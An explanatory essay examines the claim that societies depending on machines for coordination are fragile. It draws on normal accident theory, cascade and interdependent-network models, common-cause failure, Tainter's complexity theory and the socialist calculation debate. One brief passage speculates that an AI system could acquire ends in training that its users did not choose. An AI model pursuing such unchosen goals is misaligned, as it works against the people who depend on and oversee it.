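# The fragility of a society whose coordination depends on machines

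## What is the claim that a machine-managed society is fragile?

In automated coordination, machines match the actions of many people or systems without a person deciding each case. Power grids, air traffic control, payment networks, stock exchanges and delivery fleets all use it, because the work is too fast or too complex for people alone. It works very well on most days. The claim that a machine-managed society is fragile concerns what happens if the coordination fails after people have lost the ability to do the work themselves.

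The worry goes back at least to 1971, when the Italian engineer Roberto Vacca published a warning that he later updated in *coming dark age (revisited)*. Its fullest current statement is *When digital systems fail* (2026), which researchers at the Paris university Sciences Po wrote with an expert panel for the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency) and the UN's disaster-risk office. They argue that analogue skills and backup procedures have disappeared or go untested across many sectors, so people often cannot take over manually when digital systems fail at scale.

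Put as strongly and plainly as possible, the claim has four links:

1. Societies delegate the coordination of essential services to machines.
2. Those machines can fail widely and together.
3. People cannot take over in time.
4. The resulting harm is large and lasting.

All four parts must be true for the claim to hold, and they call for different kinds of evidence. Splitting the claim also helps avoid the common mistake of proving the easy part (everything runs on computers now) and treating the rest as settled. Someone who gave each part a 50% chance, assuming the earlier parts were true, would give the whole claim a 1 in 16 chance.

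### The Encyclopedia of World Problems and its counter-claim

A short version of the claim appears in *The Encyclopedia of World Problems and Human Potential*, which the Union of International Associations began in 1972, initially drawing on the stated concerns of international associations. The Encyclopedia now lists more than 56,000 problems, many with a "claim" and a "counter-claim", and the Union describes it as experimental and perpetually incomplete. It is a good record of what people have feared, but a claim's inclusion is poor evidence that it is true. For instance, the entry *Excessive dependence on computer models of complex system behaviour* still includes the refuted assertion that satellite readings show no global warming.

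*Displacement of human intelligence by machine intelligence* predicts that machines able to outthink people will severely disrupt society, "especially if the management of global society is dependent on" them to deal with its complexity. That condition is the entry's only statement of the fragility claim. The "claim" section describes machines destroying or enslaving humanity, and the "counter-claim" section describes humanity's artificial offspring outgrowing their parents, who fade away. Neither section addresses what happens to a dependent society when its machines break.

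A different entry, *Vulnerability of high technology systems*, addresses that case. It claims that planners never imagined several systems failing in parallel, that operators cut spare capacity from infrastructure because they trusted integrated systems to be available, and that they removed people from the work as costly, slow and less reliable. The counter-claim is a single sentence: "Computers are unreliable, but humans are even more unreliable."

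The claim that a machine-managed society is fragile is a serious objection, as a small example shows. Suppose a city has a hundred districts that each need a daily delivery of food, and a hundred human dispatchers plan the deliveries, one per district. If each dispatcher gets the plan wrong on one day in twenty, about five districts go short on an average day. They are rarely the same five, and their neighbours can lend them stock. Now suppose that one piece of software plans for all hundred districts and fails on one day in a thousand. The average shortage drops fiftyfold, to a tenth of a district per day. But about once in three years every district goes short on the same day, so none can borrow from a neighbour.

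The numbers are invented, and they make the dispatchers look slightly better than they should, since a flu outbreak or a snowstorm would affect many of them at once. Still, they show that the claim and the counter-claim can both be true of one city. Machines can be more reliable than humans on average and still fail in a worse pattern, with many failures on the same rare day. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad that day gets, which the counter-claim doesn't address.

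### Three ways for delegation to go wrong

Suppose the city accepts the trade-off and lets software forecast what each shop will sell, order stock from the warehouses, assign loads to lorries and set their routes.

The machine that coordinates a society may stop working. If a server that plans deliveries loses power, no plan comes out and the lorries stay in the yard. Something similar happened to British Airways in May 2017, when an accidental power cut and a botched restoration grounded more than 75,000 passengers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was one of them, recalls in *The Unsustainable Fragility of the Digital, and What to Do About It* (2017) that the airline took three days to get back to normal.

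The machine may also keep running but make bad decisions. A corrupted sales feed, for example, could lead the software to send bread to districts that have plenty and none to the districts next door. Because the lorries still run and the screens look normal, days may pass before anyone notices. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2014) describes a hypothetical chain of ordinary glitches in which one program transcribes speech wrongly, another translates the result badly, and the garbled text corrupts a third machine's instructions.

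A machine may also work toward ends that its users did not choose, which an intruder can supply. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft to FAA outage highlights the perils*, a commentary on the outages of autumn 2026, reports that in October intruders broke into the refrigeration systems of over 700 supermarkets in France and made the fridges warm up. More speculatively, an AI system could acquire such ends in training, without anyone intending it.

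The core of the fragility claim is that machines could stop working or make bad decisions, and neither requires a hostile machine. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port made the same point after disruptions to air travel and hospital networks in November 2026, as summarised in Daily Baltic's *Digital dependence can disrupt society without AI or hackers* (2026). Machines with goals of their own could make the danger much greater, but dismissing that prospect as absurd does not answer the fragility claim, because a failed server would also empty the city's shelves.

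### What would count for and against each link

*Automation dependence* means that people can no longer do a task at the needed scale or speed without a machine. If a city's dispatchers could switch off their software and still feed everyone the next day, the software is only a convenience. *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, by David Manheim, describes a dairy farm that once kept its supplies and orders on paper but might now be unable to feed its cows if the servers behind its ordering software went down.

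The usual explanation for delegation is that there was little choice. The Encyclopedia's *Uncontrollability of world social systems* says that growing populations and interaction have produced more complexity than conventional management can handle. Floridi writes that "we fight complexity with even more complexity."

Services that shrink or halt whenever the software is off would be evidence of dependence, as would a steady spread of machines from advising to operating. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see such a spread in American critical infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, they judge that AI is becoming integral to core functions faster than operators can safeguard against the risks. But a machine can be integral without being irreplaceable. If an operator regularly runs without the machine at something near normal volume, that is evidence against dependence,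 however many computers the operator has.

Much of the technical vocabulary describes how systems fail widely and together. *Brittleness* means working well within expected conditions and failing abruptly outside them. Routing software is brittle if it copes with any weekday traffic but produces no usable plan when a flood closes three bridges. Parts of a system are *tightly coupled* when there is little time, slack or choice before one part's failure affects the next, as when shops with no back-room stock depend on lorry deliveries. A *cascade* is a chain of failures in which each one causes others, as when late lorries fill the loading docks, suppliers cannot unload, and dairies have to stop collecting milk.

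Adding safeguards does not necessarily cure brittleness. *Complexity and Robustness*, a paper on the physics of engineered systems, describes a "complexity spiral" in which designers add each layer of features to deal with the weaknesses of the previous one. Its example is the airbag, which later needed sensors to estimate the passenger's size.

Manheim offers a very basic model of how dependencies add up. If a service needs all N of its components, and component i fails independently with probability F_i, then the service fails with probability

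1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2)…(1 − F_N).

With twenty components that each fail on one day in a hundred, the service fails on about 18 days in a hundred. That makes one delivery system fragile, but this link requires two to fail at once, which does not follow from the fragility of one.

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier, design or flaw. Suppose a city has two supermarket chains, and each chain's planning system fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together on one day in ten thousand. If both rent the same cloud service, and its outages cause all their failures, they fail together on one day in a hundred. *Monoculture*, the use of the same model, software or supplier by many organisations, makes such failures possible. The security researcher Scott Helme, quoted in Daily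 Sabah's *Too connected?*, describes the result as one provider's failure becoming "thousands of incidents at once".

Evidence for the claim would be a fault that spreads from one firm or sector to others, or a backup that shares the flaw of the system it backs up. Faults that stay where they began are evidence against it, and there are many of those. Manheim grants that modern computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. According to the ITU paper, too, decades of investment in redundancy let digital systems absorb routine failures, and the danger comes from shocks large enough to overwhelm that protection.

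To take over from an automated system, people need *human oversight*, the ability to understand, correct and stop it in time to make a difference. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not report, weakens this ability. For example, a dispatcher may trust a screen that shows green over a shopkeeper's phone call. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice or training after a machine takes over the task. An article in The Conversation points out that a system that handles most contingencies automatically leaves people with degraded skills for the few its designers could not foresee. This is close to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation.

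To take over from a machine, people need an *override*, which lets them stop it, and a *fallback*, which is another way of doing the task, manual or automatic, when the usual system is unavailable. A city that can switch off its route-planning system but has nobody who can plan a route has only the override. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, draws this distinction and warns that switching off an AI system may simply remove a capability people have learned to depend on.

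"In time" can be made fairly exact. Say the shops hold two days of food. People take over in time if

time to notice + time to understand + time to restart < two days,

and if the restarted service delivers enough to live on. It need not be good. A crude plan that brings bread, milk and tinned goods to every district would break the link, and the claim with it.

The best evidence would therefore come from drills and real outages in which staff tried to work by hand and somebody measured the result. The ITU report includes a scenario in which a solar storm takes out digital systems, hospital staff who trained only on electronic records cannot find patient information, and bank branches without cash turn customers away. But the report describes its timelines as illustrative and did not go through formal peer review, and the scenario illustrates the link without testing it. The WannaCry attack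 of May 2017, when malicious software locked computers across England's health service, is evidence on the other side. Hospitals cancelled appointments, sent patients home and went back to pen and paper for a few days, and Floridi reports no casualties. The fallback worked at reduced volume for a short time, but this does not show how staff would have managed after a month.

**Large and lasting harm.** *Resilience*, the ability to keep essential functions going through a failure and recover afterwards, limits harm. Long outages, deaths and slow rebuilding would support this link, while quick restoration or purely financial losses would count against it. "Large" is vague, and arguments about fragility often move from temporary disruption, such as a bad week at an airport, to the end of civilisation. It therefore helps to distinguish four degrees of harm.

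### Four degrees of harm

*Local disruption* means that one firm, city or sector loses a service for hours or days while everything around it still works. If a city's shops run low, for example, the next city sends lorries. The British Airways failure was a local disruption, even though it stranded 75,000 passengers and, according to Floridi, cost £58 million in compensation.

In a *national emergency*, essential services fail across a country or a large part of one for long enough that the government must ration or mobilise, and people may die in considerable numbers. Help can still come from abroad. Tonga's outage in January 2022 gives an idea of the scale, although a volcano caused it. The eruption cut the only submarine cable linking the islands to the world, and the country was offline for five weeks, according to the ITU. Harm counts as "severe" in the fragility claim only if it reaches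 at least the level of a national emergency. Local disruptions, however many, do not establish the claim unless they show how the same failure could grow.

A *global catastrophe* devastates much of the world and causes mass death there, leaving little outside help, but the survivors can rebuild. The food example would reach this level only if planning systems failed on several continents at the same time and stayed down for longer than food stocks lasted.

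*Collapse without recovery* means that people cannot rebuild. Manheim, one of the few writers to argue for this extreme, gives three conditions for it. First, complex systems must have no simpler replacement. Second, failures must be rare enough that people build far past the point where they could maintain or replace what they have. Third, the failures must either set off other failures or come from a single shared point. The second condition is surprising because it makes a good safety record part of the danger. If a delivery system broke every month, for example, the dispatchers would stay in practice.

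He also names three assumptions and accepts that his hypothesis of unavoidable collapse fails if any of them is false. The first is that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, will keep trading resilience for efficiency. The second is that economic growth will not produce so much abundance that robustness becomes cheap. The third is that fragility will stay hard to spot in advance. Even if a critic disproved one of these, the national emergency would still have to be dealt with.

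## Why do societies hand coordination to machines?

Some coordination has always been beyond people, and the electricity grid is a clear case. Wires store almost no energy, so power stations must produce what customers use at every moment. Engineers track the balance through the grid's frequency, which in Europe is normally 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, at first by

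(normal frequency × missing power) / (2 × energy stored in the spinning generators)

hertz per second. Take a grid whose generators store 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and which suddenly loses a 1.2-gigawatt power station. The frequency falls by 50 × 1.2 / 240 = 0.25 hertz per second. Britain's grid starts cutting off customers automatically at 48.8 hertz, and with no response at all the frequency would get there in about five seconds. Nobody can spot the fault, pick a spare power station and phone it in five seconds.

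Devices called governors balance a power grid from moment to moment by sensing a generator's speed and feeding it more steam or water when it slows. People still decide hours ahead which stations should run. Mechanical governors are older than power grids and computers, so people never did this balancing themselves and had no skill to lose to a machine.

### Too many cases for a rulebook

Machines also plan tomorrow's deliveries, even though a person would have all night to do it. The number of different situations the plan must cover explains this better than speed does.

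In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to handle the disturbances it faces, a principle he called the *law of requisite variety*. A regulator is anything that keeps a result steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or a delivery planner.

He proved this with a game for two players. D picks a disturbance, which is a row in a table. R sees D's choice and picks a response, which is a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. In the simplest case, a single response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

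Say the table has 1,000 disturbances and 20 responses. Any given outcome appears at most once per column, so at most 20 times in the whole table. R needs an outcome for all 1,000 rows, and each outcome can cover at most 20 of them, so there must be at least 1,000 / 20 = 50 different outcomes. Ashby also gives the rule in logarithms:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

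A delivery planner wants only one of those 50 outcomes, full shelves everywhere. With 20 standard plans, she can achieve this for at most 20 out of 1,000 disturbances.

Coordination gets much harder as a society grows. A city with ten bridges that may each be open or shut has 1,024 possible combinations to plan for, and a city with twenty has over a million. Each new bridge doubles the number of cases, but the city can't double its planning staff every time it builds one. Software can compute a plan for whichever case turns up, so it doesn't need a stored plan for every case.

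The law is easy to overstate, though. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a "limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to design a controller. The figure of 50 depends on Ashby's restriction, but in a real city one detour may serve for three different closures. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a response. A shop with two days of stock needs no new plan when a lorry is six hours late. The same page describes a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with just two actions, moving more or moving less.

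A growing city could hold more stock or offer fewer kinds of goods instead of buying software. But those options cost money every day, while computing has become steadily cheaper.

### Does cheap computing postpone the limit?

Choosing the software would fit a pattern that the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, traces from ancient empires to modern industry. He argues that societies exist to solve problems, and do so by adding complexity, such as more specialists, more layers of management and more information. This usually works. Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, says complexity has great practical value and points to the rise in health and lifespan over two centuries. But complexity takes energy, labour and money to maintain, and people naturally start with the solutions that need the least of these, so each further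 investment tends to bring a smaller benefit. Between 1850 and 1910, for example, American dairy farmers raised the yield per cow by 50% with better feed, better sanitation and winter milking, while output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%.

As a group grows, the number of pairs of people who might need to talk to each other grows faster. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950. According to Tainter, a society is in danger when it starts to spend its reserves on everyday running costs. Rome, for example, survived disasters in the war against Hannibal that might have destroyed it a few centuries later.

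Utah State University reports that Tainter and colleagues studied three million patents and found that research teams had grown since the mid-1970s while patents per inventor had fallen sharply. That fits his theory, but patent counts are a poor measure of what inventions are worth, and returns can shrink for a long time and still be well worth having. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), who turned the theory into a simulation in *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience*, concede that empirical evidence on how societal complexity changes over time is scarce.

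Their model is still useful for thinking about computers, although it contains none. It has 400 members, who all begin as labourers. Whenever a shock leaves the society short of energy, it makes one labourer an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but they make the labourers they are connected to more productive. Total output is

E = R × (L + C^φ),

where R is the resources available, L is the number of uncoordinated labourers, C is the number of coordinated ones, and φ measures how much coordination helps. In one run, Schunck and colleagues set φ to 1.05.

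With R at 1 and no administrators, output is 400. If twenty administrators can coordinate all 380 other members, output rises to about 511. But the society appoints more administrators after each bad year. By the time it has about a hundred, output is back to 400, and it keeps falling as more are appointed, until nobody is left to work.

Cheap computing resembles a higher φ, since it lets the same administrators achieve more. If φ rises to 1.10, output doesn't fall back to 400 until there are about 168 administrators, a much higher limit than before. This matches the paper's finding that how long the society survives depends most on how much administration can raise productivity.

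If the coordination fails, which the simulations did not include, φ drops to 1 in the formula. The society with a hundred administrators has 300 labourers left, so its output falls from 400 to about 300. The output of the society with 168 administrators falls to 232. Better coordination gave the second society more time but also led to a larger drop, because it had moved more people out of work they could do without the coordination.

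The size of that drop depends on two assumptions: that the society uses its better tools to grow more complex rather than build up reserves, and that its administrators cannot go back to labouring. In a second version of the model, members occasionally switch roles at random, and the society lasts longer. The practical question for a real society is therefore how quickly people could return to the older way of working.

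*Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) adds that computers are among the most complex things a society has to maintain. Devices contain up to 50 chemical elements, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. Computing helps to organise a complex world, which then needs more computing. The paper favours less digital technology, and its literature search excluded articles written from a pro-growth standpoint, so it probably missed the best case against that view. Computers still depend on a long supply chain, though, and a society that lost its machines might need other machines to make replacements.

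I think cheap computing does both things, then.

 

### Could a computer plan a whole economy?

Machines that can coordinate deliveries and power stations might also be able to coordinate everything else, a possibility economists argued about for much of the twentieth century. *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dahdah, 1987) dates the dispute to a 1920 article by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally because, without a market for machinery and other capital goods, planners had no basis for pricing them.

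Other economists had shown that the right prices were, in principle, the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that planners could instead start with any prices, raise them where demand exceeded supply, lower them where supply exceeded demand, and repeat until the two matched.

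In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he argued that even this was unnecessary. Once the equations were on a computer, he wrote, "we shall obtain the solution in less than a second". He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, and a slow one that causes booms and slumps before it reaches a solution. He also granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer and would have to be left to the market.

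Lange has turned out to be roughly right about the arithmetic. Solving a million linear equations by ordinary elimination takes a little under 10^18 steps, and the fastest supercomputers perform about that many per second. But his reply answered Hayek's objection of the 1930s and did not address a harder one from 1945. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, who often know them only on the spot and for a short time. A faster computer does not help if nobody has entered those facts. In a market, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

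In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) respond by treating prices as a telecommunications system, which also loses information. Tills and sensors have weakened Hayek's point since 1945, because a supermarket's computer now records every sale, though it still has no record of tomorrow's street party unless the shopkeeper reports it. Companies have computerised their internal planning and mostly left the coordination between them to markets, so there is no single planning machine whose failure would stop an economy.

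In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile began building Project Cybersyn, a small but ambitious system for coordinating state-run factories. The British management theorist Stafford Beer, who drew heavily on Ashby, helped to build it. Factories sent production figures by telex, a network of connected typewriters, to a computer in Santiago, which flagged unusual changes. Factory managers got a chance to fix a problem before it went to anyone above them. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and to direct the lorries still running.

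*Allende's Central Planning Machine*, published by the free-market outlet Mises Wire, links Cybersyn to Lange's prediction. Cybersyn was a poor test of that prediction because it never calculated prices for the economy, its best-known success came from people sending each other messages, and the military coup of September 1973 ended it before it was fully working.

### Central control or local control

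The physicist and social scientist Dirk Helbing applies a version of Hayek's argument to the age of big data. In *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (2015), he expects that as people connect more things, complexity will grow faster than the volume of data, and much faster than processing power. Central control would then get worse over time, even with better computers. In *The Self-Organizing Society* (2015), he gives the example of a big city's traffic lights, which supercomputers cannot perfectly optimise in real time. As with the bridges, the number of cases grows too quickly. A hundred junctions with four possible settings each have 4^100 combinations, or about 10^60.

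Helbing proposes breaking large systems into modules with few links between them and letting each module respond to local conditions under well-chosen rules. A fault in one module would then be less likely to spread, and different modules could try different solutions.

The argument against perfect central control is convincing, but its practical importance is less clear, because drivers only need better traffic lights than they have now, and a central computer can find a good plan without checking all 10^60 plans. Helbing also gives no measurements to support his claim that complexity grows faster than computing power. He accepts that local control can go badly wrong, as when drivers who each react sensibly to the car in front produce a traffic jam with no visible cause.

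The grid's governors are a good example of local control. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so each generator can measure it and respond without waiting for instructions, much as Hayek's manufacturers respond to the price of tin. If one governor breaks, the others still work, but the system still depends on machines. Helbing's proposals rely on networks of sensors and digital assistants, so they would change how a society's machines fail more than how much it depends on them. If every module ran the same software, even the advantage of failing independently could disappear.

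### Dependence that nobody chose

A society can come to depend on machines for coordination without anyone deciding that it should, partly because machines react faster than people. Once some traders on a stock exchange use programs that react in thousandths of a second, a dealer who reads each price before acting will keep acting too late. She has to buy a program or switch to a different kind of trading.

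Cost and competition push societies toward machines more slowly. In an example with invented numbers, a supermarket chain pays £2 million a year for a team that could plan deliveries by hand, and it expects to need the team once in twenty years. When needed, the team would save the chain £10 million and the rest of the city £100 million in hardship and disruption. Averaged over twenty years, the team is worth £0.5 million a year to the chain, which is less than it costs, so the chain closes it. The rest of the city loses a benefit worth £5 million a year, far more than the £1.5 million a year the chain gains. A public-spirited manager who kept the team would have higher costs than her rivals and might go out of business before the team was needed.

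Abandoning a technology is harder than adopting it, because once other people and institutions have organised themselves around it, an individual can hardly give it up alone. Girard and colleagues call this a ratchet effect. For example, a shop that returned to paper orders would find that its suppliers no longer accepted them.

### What automated coordination has achieved

Delegating coordination to machines can still be worthwhile. In much of the western United States, software run by California's grid operator picks the cheapest available power stations every five minutes, across areas that utilities used to balance separately. By the operator's own estimate, this saved the participating utilities more than $5 billion between late 2014 and the end of 2023. The estimate compares actual costs with a calculation of what each utility would have spent alone, but the saving would be large even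 if the estimate were considerably too high.

Some of the evidence on safety comes from American railways, where a system called positive train control automatically stops a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or take a bend too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, counted more than 150 since 1969 that the system could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died and more than 6,700 were injured. That is about six deaths a year, a modest number for an expensive system, and the count relies on the investigators' judgement of what would have happened. Still, railways get this benefit without depending much on the system, because drivers can usually keep a train moving at reduced speed when the equipment fails.

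In 2025 the US Social Security Administration put the cost of a paper cheque at about 50 cents and that of an electronic payment at under 15 cents. According to the Treasury, cheques are also 16 times as likely as electronic payments to be lost, returned undelivered or tampered with. By 2025 fewer than 1% of Social Security recipients still received cheques, so in a long failure of electronic payments the agency would have to try to print and post tens of millions of cheques a month.

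## How does a small fault become a system-wide failure?

Something is nearly always broken in a large system, and on most days nobody outside it notices. A driver calls in sick, a sensor sticks or a server restarts, and the work continues. A society coordinated by machines is fragile only if small faults can combine or cause further faults, or if the same flaw exists in many places at once.

### Small faults that combine

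The American sociologist Charles Perrow built his *normal accident theory* around faults that combine. It grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures there and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them if it had happened by itself.

Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course summary of Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, describes a chain of failures at Three Mile Island that took thirteen seconds. Water in a sealed loop carried heat away from the reactor and passed it to a second loop, which drove the turbine. The pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had triggered a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance work two days earlier had left their valves shut, and a repair tag hid one of the two warning lights.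 As heat built up, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the first loop, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed the valve as closed because the light registered only the command to close.

The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the cooling water. Meanwhile, a gauge reading made it look as if a tank was about to overfill, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not noticed what the others had missed.

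Perrow explains such accidents with two properties. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. The opposite is a *linear* system, such as an assembly line, where a stoppage holds up the next station and everyone can see why. The other property is tight coupling, the lack of time and slack between parts. Perrow has an example for each combination:

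| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Unexpected problems are common at a university, but if a lecturer falls ill, someone can find a substitute or move the class. A failing dam leaves no time to arrange substitutes, but the engineers can understand what has gone wrong. When a nuclear plant fails, the operators don't have the time they need to work out what is happening.

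Testing cannot find every dangerous combination of parts. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible sets of four, too many to check. Extra safety devices help, but they can also cause new problems. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011).

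Perrow concluded that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with tight coupling and complex interactions, by which he meant that they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He also argued that an organisation can hardly manage both features at once, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, while complex interactions require decisions by the people closest to the equipment.

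Perrow applies the theory to single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, so it gives only limited support to fears about whole societies. When the year 2000 arrived, some old programs could not handle the date, and cash machines, credit card systems and power plants failed in some places, but these failures did not set off others. Perrow took this as a sign that the world is less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. The episode supports his conclusion only in part, because organisations had already repaired a great deal of software and were watching for trouble.

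### When one failure causes others

A *branching model* is the simplest way to describe a cascade. Say that each failure directly causes m others on average. One initial failure then leads to m more, which lead to m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

If each failure causes an average of m further failures, the expected total from one initial fault, including the fault itself, is 1/(1 − m). The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9, and 20 when m is 0.95. The increase from 0.9 to 0.95 would be hard to spot in any single incident, but it doubles the expected damage. If m reaches 1, the formula no longer works, and a cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail.

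Outcomes vary widely around these averages. If each failure triggers others at random, with the number following a Poisson distribution, then at an m of 0.9 about 41% of initial faults cause nothing further. Fewer than 2% lead to more than a hundred failures, but these produce about a third of all the damage. Even at an m of 1.1, which is past the danger point, 82% of initial faults die out. The chance that five in a row die out is then 38%, so a short run of minor incidents is poor evidence that a system is safe.

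The model gives a failed corner shop the same weight as a failed hospital, leaves out how quickly failures follow one another, and includes an unlimited supply of parts that never fail twice. Its most serious simplification is keeping m fixed. During a cascade, m falls when operators isolate a fault and rises when damage ties up all the repair crews.

Helbing, in *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), simulated a case where damage uses up the means of repair. An infection spreads over a grid of 2,500 points, most of which have four neighbours. At each step, an infected point has an 8% chance of infecting each neighbour and a 40% chance of recovering, so on average it stays infected for 2.5 steps and infects at most 0.8 others. A few points have an extra link to a distant point, which raises this maximum to 1.0.

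In a simulated epidemic on a grid, each recovery uses 80 units from a shared budget, and each healthy point adds one unit per step, so a fully healthy grid produces enough for about 31 recoveries per step. If an outbreak needs more than that for long enough, the reserve runs out and recovery stops. The infection then spreads explosively, even though the chance of passing it on at each step has not changed. This is a good reason to stop a cascade early, while there are still resources for repair.

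The simulation shows that such a runaway can happen under rules Helbing chose, but not that any real network follows those rules. Most of the paper is argument and analogy. Helbing compares cascades to the chain reaction in nuclear fission and asks whether humans have built a "global time bomb", but he does not estimate m for the world's power grids, banks or supply chains. His real examples include crowd disasters, in which tightly packed people pass pressure from body to body until some fall and suffocate, although nobody meant any harm. These examples show that sensible people can produce a disaster together, but crowds are very different from economies.

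He also uses established mathematics about extreme losses. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^a. If a is between 1 and 2, losses have a finite average but no finite standard deviation, and if a is 1 or less, they have no finite average either. A country cannot lose more than everything it has, so real losses do have a finite average. But when a is that low, the average of past losses may be a very bad guide to the next one.

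### Networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out how failures could cascade between networks that depend on each other in this way.

One model has two networks, A and B, in which each point in A and its partner in B depend on each other. Some points in A are removed at random, along with their partners. This cuts other points off from the main connected cluster of A, and those count as failed too. Their partners in B then fail, which cuts off more points in B, whose partners in A fail in turn. This continues until no more points fail.

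Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for infinitely large networks with random links. If each point has k links on average, a single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its points survive the initial damage. A dependent pair needs more than 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per point, a single network can lose up to 75% of its points before the main cluster disappears, while the pair can lose only about 39%.

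The pair also fails more abruptly than a single network. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually towards nothing as the damage grows. The pair's main cluster still contains about 31% of the original points just before the threshold and disappears just after it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later research, describes the same contrast between isolated and interdependent networks. An operator who had only seen isolated networks fail would expect more warning than an interdependent pair gives.

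Another of their results is that hubs, points with very many links, make two networks that depend on each other more vulnerable to random failures. This reverses the standard advice for a single network, which withstands such failures better if it has a few hubs. The difference arises because a hub in one network may rely on a point in the other that has hardly any links. For the same average number of links per point, a network with more hubs also has more of these poorly connected points.

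The thresholds are proven for infinite random networks, and simulations of finite networks closely matched them. Power and communications networks are only an illustration in the 2009 paper. Real power stations don't necessarily stop as soon as they lose a data link, and many computer centres have batteries and generators. A follow-up with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also considers networks that only partly depend on each other, which is closer to how infrastructure works. Whether a real country is near a threshold depends on how many of its links are indispensable, which can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

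### Failures with a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several systems directly, so it doesn't have to spread from one to another. The two supermarket chains that rented the same cloud service shared all their failures. If two payment networks each fail in 1% of months and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same month 0.01% of the time, or about once in 830 years. If they share even a few failures, this will happen much more often.

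Now suppose that a tenth of each network's failures come from a cause they share, such as a common supplier. In 0.1% of months the shared cause takes down both. Each network also fails for its own reasons in 0.9% of months, and these failures occasionally coincide, so the total is

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%.

Both networks now fail together about once in 77 years, eleven times as often as before, although each is as reliable as it was. Adding a third network with the same exposure barely helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which another network would not remove. All three would fail together about once in 83 years, compared with about once in 83,000 years if they were independent.

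The size of the shared fraction is hard to learn from experience. Ten years of monthly records would probably contain no joint failure whether or not the networks shared a supplier. The company would have to look for common components directly, but if both networks have a good record, it may have little reason to look.

Backups can also make people careless. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, which managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. Because the first seal's failure led to the second's, multiplying their failure rates would have underestimated the risk of both failing.

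### Strong against the shocks that designers expect

Designers have limited money and spend it on the failures they consider likely. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle modeled how this affects a system, and they call their model *highly optimized tolerance*. *Complexity and Robustness* explains it with a toy forest on a checkerboard. Each square holds either a tree or a firebreak, and a spark that lands on a tree burns every tree connected to it. The designer wants as many trees as possible and knows where sparks usually land. The best layouts have dense blocks of trees with thin firebreaks between them.

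The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simpler forest, a strip of 120 trees with room for six firebreaks, where 95% of sparks land in the western half. The best layout cuts the west into six blocks of ten trees and leaves the east as one block of sixty. An average spark then burns 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5 trees, compared with about 17 if the firebreaks were evenly spaced. But if the weather changes and sparks start to land evenly across the strip, an average spark burns 35 trees in this layout and still about 17 in the evenly spaced one.

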